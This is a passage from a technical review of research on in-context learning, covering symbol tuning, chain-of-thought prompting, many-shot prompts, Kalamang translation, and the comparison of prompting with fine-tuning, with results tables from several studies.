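| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning helped most when the labels were arbitrary. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy with normal labels by 6 to 7 points, possibly because that model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. The larger models improved in every setting.

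Symbol tuning also weakened the prior and restored much of the ability to follow reversed labels, although its training data contained none. Accuracy on reversed labels rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the 62-billion-weight model and 34.0 for the largest. The models then followed reversed labels about as well as the original PaLM base models, or better. But instruction tuning had left Flan-PaLM so far below chance that these gains raised average accuracy only to about the level of guessing.

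Sorensen and colleagues aimed at steerability more broadly, including tasks with no single correct answer. Their method, also called Spectrum Tuning, starts from the base model:

1. Choose a task at random, and shuffle a set of its examples.
2. Write the task's description and then the examples one after another, like a long few-shot prompt. Leave out the description in a fifth of cases.
3. Train the model to predict each output from everything before it. Ignore its errors on the description and the inputs.
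4. Stop after one pass through the data, so that the model does not start to memorise particular outputs.

The loss for one sequence is:

loss = −Σ log P(output *k*, given the description, examples 1 to *k* − 1 and input *k*)

With only a description to go on, the model keeps its loss on the first output low by spreading probability over everything that fits. On later outputs it does so by narrowing its prediction as the examples accumulate, and by no more than they justify. (When there is no description, the training ignores the first output too.)

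On held-out tasks from other sources, Spectrum Tuning mostly returned models to the level of their base versions. On multiple-choice tasks, it gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, but accuracy was the same in 10, higher in 3 and lower in 2. On ordinary capability tests, the models did about as well as base models and generally worse than models tuned in the usual way. So the method avoids the loss of steerability partly by giving up some of the gains from usual tuning.

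Sorensen and colleagues also applied their method to models that had already undergone ordinary tuning. Loss on multiple-choice tasks was only 8% higher than when they started from base models, whereas without the extra training it was 2.6 times as high. This agrees with Pandere and colleagues' finding that tuning weakens a mechanism without removing it.

The format of the training data may matter more for steerability than the choice of tasks. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on a small set of tasks with single right answers, the multiple-choice loss was the same as with an equally small sample of their own data. Their own data led to more varied outputs, with 35.5 different valid answers from three examples, compared with 21.2.

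*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes a system that won both tracks of a competition on predicting how individual people would rate texts, for example whether they would find an online exchange ironic. Sorensen and Choi took a base Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, applied Spectrum Tuning, and then fine-tuned it on sequences in which every rating came from the same person. At test time, the prompt included as many earlier ratings as would fit from the person whose ratings it was predicting.

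| Version of the system | Error rate on irony | Average distance from sarcasm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 |
| Only one example in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 0.303 | 0.157 |
| No fine-tuning on the raters | 0.316 | 0.191 |
| Neither form of training | 0.336 | 0.192 |

The examples mattered on both tasks, but without training the model used them poorly. On irony, its error rate of 0.336 was worse than the 0.316 from always predicting the most frequent label. Spectrum Tuning made a significant difference only on irony. Neither form of training helped on the competition's two smaller datasets, which had 50 test items each.

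Fine-tuning can also use sequences of examples from the user's own task. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, trained Gemma 2 models on few-shot prompts built from one task's labelled examples, then put examples in the prompt again at test time. On the 11 datasets that Wei, Hou and colleagues had used for testing, a model with only 2 billion weights averaged 84.3%, almost exactly the score of the symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM with 540 billion weights. With examples in the prompt but without this fine-tuning, the smaller model averaged 74.9%. The method needs a separate training run for each task, on up to 100 labelled examples. Plain instructions still helped after this training. When the researchers reversed the labels of a navigation task, adding a sentence to the prompts that announced the reversal improved results markedly.

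Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, offer an account of what such training adds, based on experiments with a tiny two-layer model. They pretrained it on artificial text that gave eight kinds of fact about each of 256 subjects, much as an encyclopedia might give a landmark's country and year of construction. The model learned the facts, but after a prompt equivalent to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," it could not infer that the next word should be a country. Fine-tuning it on sequences of examples that covered half the subjects solved this for the other half too. The model already had the facts about those subjects, so fine-tuning taught it to use examples to decide which fact to retrieve.

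Pretraining did not teach this, partly because the artificial text contained no lists of that kind. Real web text contains many such lists, and large base models can infer these patterns without any fine-tuning.

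## How many examples help: none, a few or thousands

Brown and colleagues rarely gave GPT-3 more than 100 examples, because few more fit in its context window. Models can now take in thousands, and they also solve many problems without any. The useful number depends on the task. Recent models do as well on school mathematics with no examples as with eight. But a model's scores can keep rising for hundreds of examples when it has to sort messages into 150 categories or translate a language missing from its training text.

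### Examples with the reasoning written out

An ordinary example gives a question and its answer. A worked example puts a chain of thought between them, as in this invented problem.

An ordinary example gives a question and its answer, such as "A shop has 12 lamps, sells 5 and receives 8 more. How many lamps does it have? The answer is 15."

Worked example
A shop has 12 lamps, sells 5 and receives 8 more. How many lamps does it have?
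-> The shop had 12 lamps. After selling 5 it had 7. 7 + 8 = 15. The answer is 15.
```

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight worked examples by hand and put them in front of mathematical word problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps, Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM solved 17.9% after eight ordinary examples and 56.9% after eight worked ones. The method helped only models with about 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with ordinary examples. On problems that take a single step, even the large models gained little or nothing.

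To find out why the method worked, Wei and colleagues changed what came between question and answer:

- When the examples showed only an equation, scores on GSM8K hardly rose, though scores on one-step and two-step problems did.
- When they showed a row of dots as long as the equation, which gives the model extra computation but no content, scores matched those from ordinary examples.
- When the reasoning came after the answer, scores again matched those from ordinary examples.

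The steps have to come before the answer because a language model predicts each token from all the text so far. Once "After selling 5 it had 7" is in the text, the rest is much easier to predict.

The same eight examples were used for four of the five sets of problems, and versions written by three different people all produced large gains. Since so few examples worked on several tests, they probably got the model to use a way of answering it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it much mathematics.

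### One sentence instead of the examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested that idea by removing the examples. They used two prompts:

1. They gave the model the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and it wrote out its reasoning.
2. They gave it the question and its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and it wrote the answer.

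The table gives the percentage of problems that text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, solved on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 ordinary examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 worked examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| 8 worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
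| 8 worked examples that include the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

On both tests, the sentence alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from eight worked examples. It also raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a base model, from 12.5% to 43.0%. So the models could already reason in steps, and the examples had mostly prompted them to do it. Scores were still 8 points higher with worked examples on GSM8K and 14 points higher on MultiArith, but Kojima and colleagues found that the examples helped less when their questions differed in type from the test question. The sentence did not help on tests of common sense.

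### A scoring error and the fading benefit

Later models lost even that advantage. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

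At first the examples seemed to help. Widely used testing software took the last number in a reply to GSM8K as the answer. Worked examples end with a phrase like "The answer is 15", and models that saw them tended to end the same way. Without examples, a model might box the correct 15 and then add that this includes the 8 new lamps, and the software would read its answer as 8. Once Cheng and colleagues made the software read the box, the prompt without examples scored higher than any other. (The bug in Dwivedi and Soni's study had the opposite effect and made examples look harmful.)

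The first comparison was lopsided because only the scores without examples were corrected. Later comparisons applied the correction to every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including at random. Scores with examples were mostly the same as or lower than scores without them. Varying the number of examples occasionally raised the GSM8K score by about 0.2 percentage points, or about three of its 1,319 questions. On MATH, examples nearly always lowered the score.

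Weaker models still benefited from examples, which clearly improved Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. But Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer model with far fewer weights than Llama 2 7B, did best without examples, so the benefit depends on a model's training as well as its size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need it in the prompt.

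They also checked whether the examples were too easy by replacing the handwritten solutions with ones from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples generally worked better than the old ones, and with six from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH than it did with no examples. In most other cases, models did as well or better with no examples.

### Replacing the examples with noise

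Still using the faulty software, Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of the examples had any effect by replacing them with "xxx". They replaced first the question, then the question and the reasoning, and finally everything, including the closing "So the answer is". Accuracy fell with each step, and with everything replaced it matched that of a prompt without examples. Much of the apparent benefit had come from the closing phrase, which got the model to write its answer where the software looked for it.

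They then corrupted the examples given to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy barely changed in most cases, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced.

Cheng and colleagues found that the content of the examples added almost nothing to the accuracy of recent models on two mathematics tests, and they tested no other kind of reasoning. This finding holds up, but their conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples goes too far. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 of the same problems wrong both times, so the examples did change which problems it solved. The researchers also cite low attention scores (a measure of how much the model draws on each part of the prompt) for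 the examples, but their main illustration comes from a single question and one small component of one model.

### What developers advise for reasoning models

Developers can train reasoning models with little or no human reasoning for them to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that human examples put a ceiling on what a model can do, because they tie it to human ways of solving a problem. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model using only reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those with the correct result and the required format. Training then used each answer's score relative to the others:

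advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its reasoning was often hard to read, so for the final R1 DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of written-out solutions, which served as examples in training rather than in the prompt.

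OpenAI's advice for its early reasoning models was "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed", as quoted on Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI also advised against the phrase "think step by step" because these models already reason that way, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against any few-shot prompts for R1, on the grounds that they lower performance on complex tasks.

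The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on few-shot examples. Its recommended prompts are written instructions, but for visual work it suggests giving the model a reference image to convey "details that are hard to describe in words".

### Where examples still help strong models

Examples also help with text tasks that depend on a convention that is hard to put into an instruction and can't be worked out by reasoning. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. Its accuracy rose from 76.77% without examples to 91.29% with 30, and was no better with 40 or 50. The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention, which may be why examples helped a reasoning model so much.

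Examples help less where a model is already accurate. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four. When GPT-5.2 was asked to reason first, its F1 score rose from 86.69 to 88.06 on AG News and from 95.31 to 96.22 on SST-2. On two more subjective tests, one of them on sarcasm, its scores improved by nearly 4%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often improved by over 10%. On AG News its score rose by 7.75 points when it answered directly but by only 1.07 when it reasoned first, so reasoning had already provided much of the examples' benefit. Examples can also lower scores, and Qwen3-8B's direct answers got about 4% worse on a test of sorting questions by type.

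Predicting how people will choose to travel gave a similar result. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) reports that one to ten examples improved most models' predictions, but not always those of the strong reasoning models. The comparison used whichever number of examples worked best for each model. This favours the few-shot prompts, so the cases without a gain are stronger evidence that examples don't always help.

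Examples can greatly improve even the newest models' performance on an unfamiliar task. Matsutani and colleagues gave their fruit-grid puzzle to GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, with 0, 2, 8 or 32 solved puzzles in the prompt. All three improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32. The researchers also shuffled the walk that describes the grid, to test whether the models were only ruling out unlikely fruits. Scores were clearly lower with the shuffled walk, so elimination cannot explain the whole gain. However, the researchers had switched off reasoning in two models, set it to low in Gemini and allowed only 16 tokens per reply. It is unclear whether the examples would still matter if the models could work through the puzzle first.

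Examples help less reliably when the model lacks expert knowledge. In Lai, Zheng and colleagues' *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), models answered questions about microscope images and other measurements of materials. Examples helped some models and made others worse, and all the models performed well below human experts.

### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Giving a model hundreds or thousands of examples is called many-shot in-context learning. According to *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024), Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested it on Google's Gemini 1.5 and found improvements over few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues studied it in smaller open models, mainly on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 possible labels, such as "lost or stolen card" for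 a message to a bank. The examples averaged about 25 tokens, so GPT-3's context window would have held about 80.

Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token window by 36.8 points on average and by up to 50.8. The table compares this version with the original model, which has a window of about 4,000 tokens. The last column gives the original model's accuracy when a standard search method filled the prompt with the examples from the whole training set that were most similar to each test question. Each figure in the table is the best score across the different numbers of examples.

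| Dataset | Labels | Short window, random examples | Long window, random examples | Short window, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| TREC-fine (finer question types) | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Banking-77 (messages to a bank) | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Clinic-150 (requests of many kinds) | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

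Simple counting explains much of the gain on datasets with many labels. If all labels are equally common and the examples are random, the share of labels that no example shows is on average:

share of labels missing = (1 − 1 ÷ number of labels)^(number of examples)

| Labels | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 77 | 88% | 27% | 0% |
| 151 | 94% | 51% | 0.1% |

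With 10 examples and 151 labels, the model is given no example of the correct label for most test questions. It can still guess from the label's name, since the researchers allowed only valid labels as output, but it has no examples showing where "meal suggestion" ends and a similar category begins.

Examples similar to the question reach almost the same scores with a short window because they are likely to include the right label, but each question then needs its own prompt. With many examples, selection matters less. On Banking-77, the advantage of similar examples over random ones shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. Order also mattered less, as reordering 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as reordering 10.

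### Looking up examples in a long prompt

Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the model combines all the examples into one general rule or finds the few that are relevant to the question. They restricted the model so that it could process each example using only a small number of others, but could still use all of them for the test question. If the model had to combine distant examples into a rule, this should have lowered accuracy. But when they divided the Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50, the model kept 95% of its accuracy. With blocks of fewer than 10, accuracy fell to almost zero, so each example needs some neighbours as context. They conclude that most of the gain comes from looking up relevant examples in the prompt.

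Neighbouring examples also need to have varied labels. When the researchers sorted 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points.

In these tests, extra examples sometimes stopped helping but never did significant harm. This is partly because Bertsch and colleagues left out tasks on which other researchers had found that long prompts did not help. They excluded these tasks because scores were near zero or already falling with a handful of examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), however, reports that accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples even in the larger models.

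Stronger models reached a plateau sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 Clinic-150 examples, this time without restricting the output to valid labels. Accuracy rose at first, partly because the models produced fewer invalid labels, and soon levelled off. The experiment was a single run on one dataset with models from 2024.

### Translating Kalamang from one book

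The most striking claim about long prompts was that a model could learn a language from them. Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test called Machine Translation from One Book for Kalamang, a Papuan language with so little presence on the web that a model can have learned little or none of it in pretraining. The prompt contains a grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs (*Cartridges*, 2025). Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could translate with these materials, and Google's Gemini team ran the test on Gemini 1.5, whose million-token context window holds the whole book.

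Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, objected that nobody had separated the grammatical explanations from the translated sentences that illustrate them. They also criticised the earlier teams' evaluations. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. The person whose translations were compared with the models' was not fluent, may have learned from the test sentences, and in the Gemini test rated both their own translations and the model's.

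Aycock and colleagues split the book in two and gave the parts separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, to find out where the ability came from. They scored translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with the reference.

| What the prompt contained | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
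|---|---|---|---|
| No information about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five sentence pairs for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The book's sentences, the word list and 400 further sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 further sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

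The book's explanations didn't improve translation into English. The translated part of the book alone scored 34.7, while the whole book, which is more than five times as long, scored 34.4. Adding the 400 further sentence pairs to a prompt with the whole book and the word list raised the score from 39.6 to 46.1 and made the prompt only about 4% longer.

For translation into Kalamang, a prompt with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than one with only its translated sentences. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the book's explanations also mention Kalamang words. Across their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and prompts with explanations followed the same trend as those without. Adding a word-by-word analysis to the translated sentences brought the score to 33.7, which nearly closed the gap. Still,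 the highest score came from a prompt that included the explanations, so they may help a little when the model has to write Kalamang.

For translation into Kalamang, prompts with five sentence pairs per word worked better than the whole book, with less than 1% of the text. As with messages to a bank, a few relevant examples can work better than a long prompt that contains them somewhere. For Nepali and Guarani, which appear to some extent in training data, the translated sentences also did as well as the whole book or better in most comparisons.

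Grammatical information helped slightly with questions about grammar. Aycock and colleagues also had the model label the grammatical role of each part of a Kalamang word. It got 21.0% of the parts right with the book's explanations, 45.4% with the translated sentences, and 46.1% with the sentences and a short standardised list of the language's features, such as its word order. The form of the information seems to matter, since the book describes Kalamang for linguists rather than teaching it to learners.

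Their prompt required the translation on the first line of the reply, which left no room for a chain of thought. A model that could reason first might make better use of a rule. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models to reason about the dictionary entries, few sentence pairs and two grammar passages in the prompt before translating. The reward was the similarity between the model's translation and the reference. They trained a separate Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights for each version of the prompt, using other languages so that Kalamang stayed new to the models. The scores here are chrF, which does not count words, so they are not directly comparable with those above.

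| What the prompt contained | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None of the three | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Leaving out the grammar lowered the score by at most 1.5 points, while leaving out the sentence pairs lowered it by 7 to 9. Even with the full prompt, the trained model translated a sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". So the result of Aycock and colleagues also holds for a small model that reasons first. But this is a weak test of grammar, because the software chose the two passages by how much text they shared with the sentence, and a relevant rule may share none. Šnajdr and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models learned some features of invented languages from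 descriptions of their grammar, but not the more complex ones. It is still unclear whether a current reasoning model could use a whole grammar.

### Tasks that still reward more examples

In both the Kalamang and banking-message tasks, each example holds a fact the model lacks, and a new case usually needs only a few of those facts. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks of this kind, where finding the most similar examples is enough, from tasks that require understanding all the examples together. It tested 12 models with long context windows. The best ones still did well on the first kind of task with 64,000 tokens of examples, but many models got much worse on the second kind at just 16,000.

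More examples help most when a task involves many categories, words or personal preferences that the model cannot know in advance. The gains shrink once the prompt covers most cases. R1 needed about 30 examples to reach that point on a task with five levels of sentiment, and a small model needed hundreds on a task with 151 categories. When the model already has the skill, as with school mathematics, examples mainly affect the form of the answer, and an instruction can do that too. When the examples make sense only together, a longer prompt can lower the score.

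For tasks that benefit from more examples, the difficulty becomes finding enough. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested long prompts on 18 datasets and found that collecting enough examples to fill the model's context window had become a bigger problem than choosing the best ones. Some datasets were too small to fill it, and adding artificially generated examples improved performance by 5%.

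## Showing the examples compared with training on them

Someone with a few dozen labelled examples can put them in the prompt or fine-tune a model on them. Brown and colleagues mostly compared GPT-3 with systems trained on far more examples than it received, which left open whether 32 examples are better used for prompting or for fine-tuning.

### Small models trained on 32 examples

Within months, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, answered with ALBERT, a Google model with 223 million weights. ALBERT learned in pretraining to fill in words missing from a text, so they turned each SuperGLUE task into fill-in-the-blank questions. They called the method pattern-exploiting training, or PET:

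1. Write several patterns for the task. For restaurant reviews, one pattern adds "It was ___" and counts "great" as positive and "terrible" as negative.
2. For each pattern, fine-tune three copies of the model on the 32 examples, so that the right word becomes more likely.
3. Let all the copies together label a large set of unlabelled texts.
4. Train one final model on those labels.

A variant, iPET, repeats the labelling and training over several rounds. PET averaged 74.0 on the test questions and iPET 75.4, while GPT-3, with 785 times as many weights, averaged 71.8. GPT-3 did better than PET on some tasks, such as RTE (69.0% to 67.2%). On WiC, which involves comparing word senses, PET did no better than guessing (50.7%), even though ALBERT processes text in both directions. GPT-3 also scored at chance level.

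Besides the 32 examples, PET used up to 20,000 unlabelled texts per task and patterns written by people. The unlabelled texts served mainly to train a single small model from the group of fine-tuned copies. On the three tasks where Schick and Schütze tried skipping that step, the group did slightly better than the single model (68.0 against 66.6). The choice of model mattered more, as replacing ALBERT with RoBERTa, a similar model, lowered the average on those tasks by 8 points. Schick and Schütze had picked ALBERT because it did best on SuperGLUE when trained on the full datasets, so labelled data beyond the 32 examples indirectly influenced their choice.

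For most tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new set of 32 examples for each test question, so GPT-3 also used far more than 32 labelled examples over a whole test, though only 32 for any one answer. Using many sets evens out the luck of which examples are drawn, whereas PET depended on one fixed set. When Schick and Schütze tried three different sets, PET's average scores across the three tasks were 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6, one for each set, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. PET's small lead is therefore uncertain, although it clearly performed about as well as the much larger GPT-3.

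They also compared the two methods on one model, XLNet, which can take longer inputs than ALBERT. On CB, an inference task, fine-tuning with PET scored 88.7% and putting the examples in the prompt scored 56.3%. On RTE the scores were 60.4% and 49.5%. For a small model of that period, training on the examples worked better than putting them in the prompt.

### Cost and accuracy

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, started from the 11-billion-weight T0, which had already been instruction-tuned on many tasks. Their method, T-Few, leaves T0's weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones, 4.2 megabytes per task, that strengthen or weaken signals inside the network. The training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong options. The table gives median accuracy on nine datasets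 left out of T0's tuning, with 20 to 70 examples each.

| Method | Weights | Accuracy | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | 72.4% | 1.1 trillion |
| T0, no examples | 11 billion | 66.9% | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt | 13 billion | 60.3% | 100 trillion |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt | 175 billion | 66.6% | 1,400 trillion |

Most of GPT-3's cost comes from rereading the examples. The typical prompt had 41 examples of 98 tokens, and the question with its answer options had 103 tokens:

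GPT-3: 2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103) ≈ 1,400 trillion operations

T-Few: 11 billion × 103 ≈ 1.1 trillion operations

The factor of 2 is missing for T0 because each token passes through only half of that network. Training T-Few took about 27,000 trillion operations, the same number as 20 GPT-3 predictions. If GPT-3's operator stored the results of processing the examples and reused them, each prediction would take about 41 times less computation. T-Few's total computation, including training, would then fall below GPT-3's after roughly 800 predictions.

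Instruction tuning had already brought T0 level with the largest GPT-3, and training on the examples added 5.5 points. T0 did worse with the examples in its prompt than without them. T-Few depended on first training its new parameters for 100,000 steps on T0's tuning datasets. Liu and colleagues had developed the T-Few recipe by testing a smaller T0 on the same held-out datasets, which tilts the comparison slightly in its favour.

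RAFT is a cleaner test, with 11 practical classification tasks, 50 labelled examples for each, no validation set and hidden test answers. T-Few scored 75.8%, the human baseline 73.5%, PET 69.6% and GPT-3 62.7%. This is good evidence for T-Few as a whole, but it cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the systems differ in size and earlier training.

### New facts in the prompt and in the weights

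A fairer comparison gives one model the same information once in its prompt and once through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It used invented facts, which the model could not have learned in pretraining, and asked questions that required reversing or combining them.

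```
Given:  femp are more dangerous than glon
Test:   glon are [less / more] dangerous than femp

Given:  All glon are yomp. All troff are glon.
Test:   How are troff and yomp related?  -> All troff are yomp
```

In the prompt condition, the whole training set was in the context window. Both conditions were scored by the likelihood of each answer option.

The clearest result came from descriptions of fictional celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had created to study the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. Some celebrities appeared in the training data only with the name before the description, and others in both orders. At test, the model read a description of a celebrity from the first group and chose among four names. With the training data in the prompt, Gemini was almost always right. After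 fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, and its accuracy fell well below the 25% expected from guessing because it preferred names that had come after a description in training.

The training objective helps to explain this. Fine-tuning on a name followed by a description makes the description more likely after the name, but does not directly make the name more likely after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it to find the description from the name or the name from the description.

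Prompting also did better on the invented comparisons, by a smaller margin, and much better on the syllogisms. The largest dataset was a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties, described in 2,200 short articles that used made-up nouns, verbs and adjectives. The prompt included only an eighth of these articles, because they repeated one another and very long prompts made the model perform worse. Prompting still did moderately better than fine-tuning, mostly on reversals and syllogisms.

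The advantage had limits:

- When the articles gave only one fact about a category, namely its parent category, the prompt was barely better than fine-tuning, and both did poorly.
- Fine-tuning alone beat guessing on reversals within the hierarchy, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer.
- With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some tests, including syllogisms.
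- Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the prompt much less effective.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the fine-tuning. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full training set and asked it to write out what followed from each document in turn. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences came close to the prompt's accuracy on the celebrities and beat it in many of the hierarchy tests. The inferences state only what the original data already implied, but in a form that training can use. This moves the extra computation from each later question to a single round of preparation.

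A preliminary experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. The model had to transform formulas by invented rules, such as changing sin to "meep". Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its results changed little with more examples, while fine-tuning kept improving.

### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with artificial languages in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Each language is a set of strings that a grammar can produce. In one grammar, one unit can be "6 5" or "6 4 5", another "3 1" or "1 2 3", and a third "9 8 7" or "8 7". Higher-level rules set the order of the units. "6 5 3 1 8 7" is legal, but "6 5 3 1 8 8" is not, because a 7 must follow every 8.

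They gave 18 base models, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. There were no instructions. For each model they kept the best number of passes through the data in fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions in the prompt. Their measure was whether the model found legal strings more probable than strings with a single error:

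score = P(a random legal string has a lower loss than a random faulty one)

A model that has learned nothing scores 0.5. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting for most models, and its lead grew with more examples, though Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B scored nearly as well with the prompt alone.

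Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on languages made by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well on the language with one rule changed but poorly on the others.

Prompting was also more sensitive than training to the choice of symbols. With the same grammar, performance dropped most when the strings were made of tokens that are rare in pretraining data. This fits Gemini's trouble with nonsense names, and Niu and colleagues' finding that models copy rare tokens less reliably.

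### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies test different kinds of generalisation. The answers to the questions about invented facts followed logically from the training data, but the model had not practised them in that form. In the grammar study, nothing in the training strings indicates which rule will change, so neither method could work out the altered rule, and one would expect a tie. The familiar strings tested exactly what fine-tuning had trained the model to do, which was to make strings of this kind more probable.

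Differences between the models may matter as much. Gemini 1.5 Flash is instruction-tuned and has a very long context window, while the grammar study used only base models of at most 13 billion weights. The prompt's advantage was also smaller with the smaller version of Gemini. The materials differ too, since a sentence such as "All troff are glon" has a familiar English form despite its invented nouns, unlike a string of digits.

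Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that prompting and fine-tuning can differ even when their accuracy is the same. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line the pair fell on. With the same examples in the same order, the two methods reached similar accuracy. However, the prompted model tended to judge pairs by which number was larger, so it did best when the correct line was close to the one where the two numbers are equal. The fine-tuned model had a weaker version of this bias.

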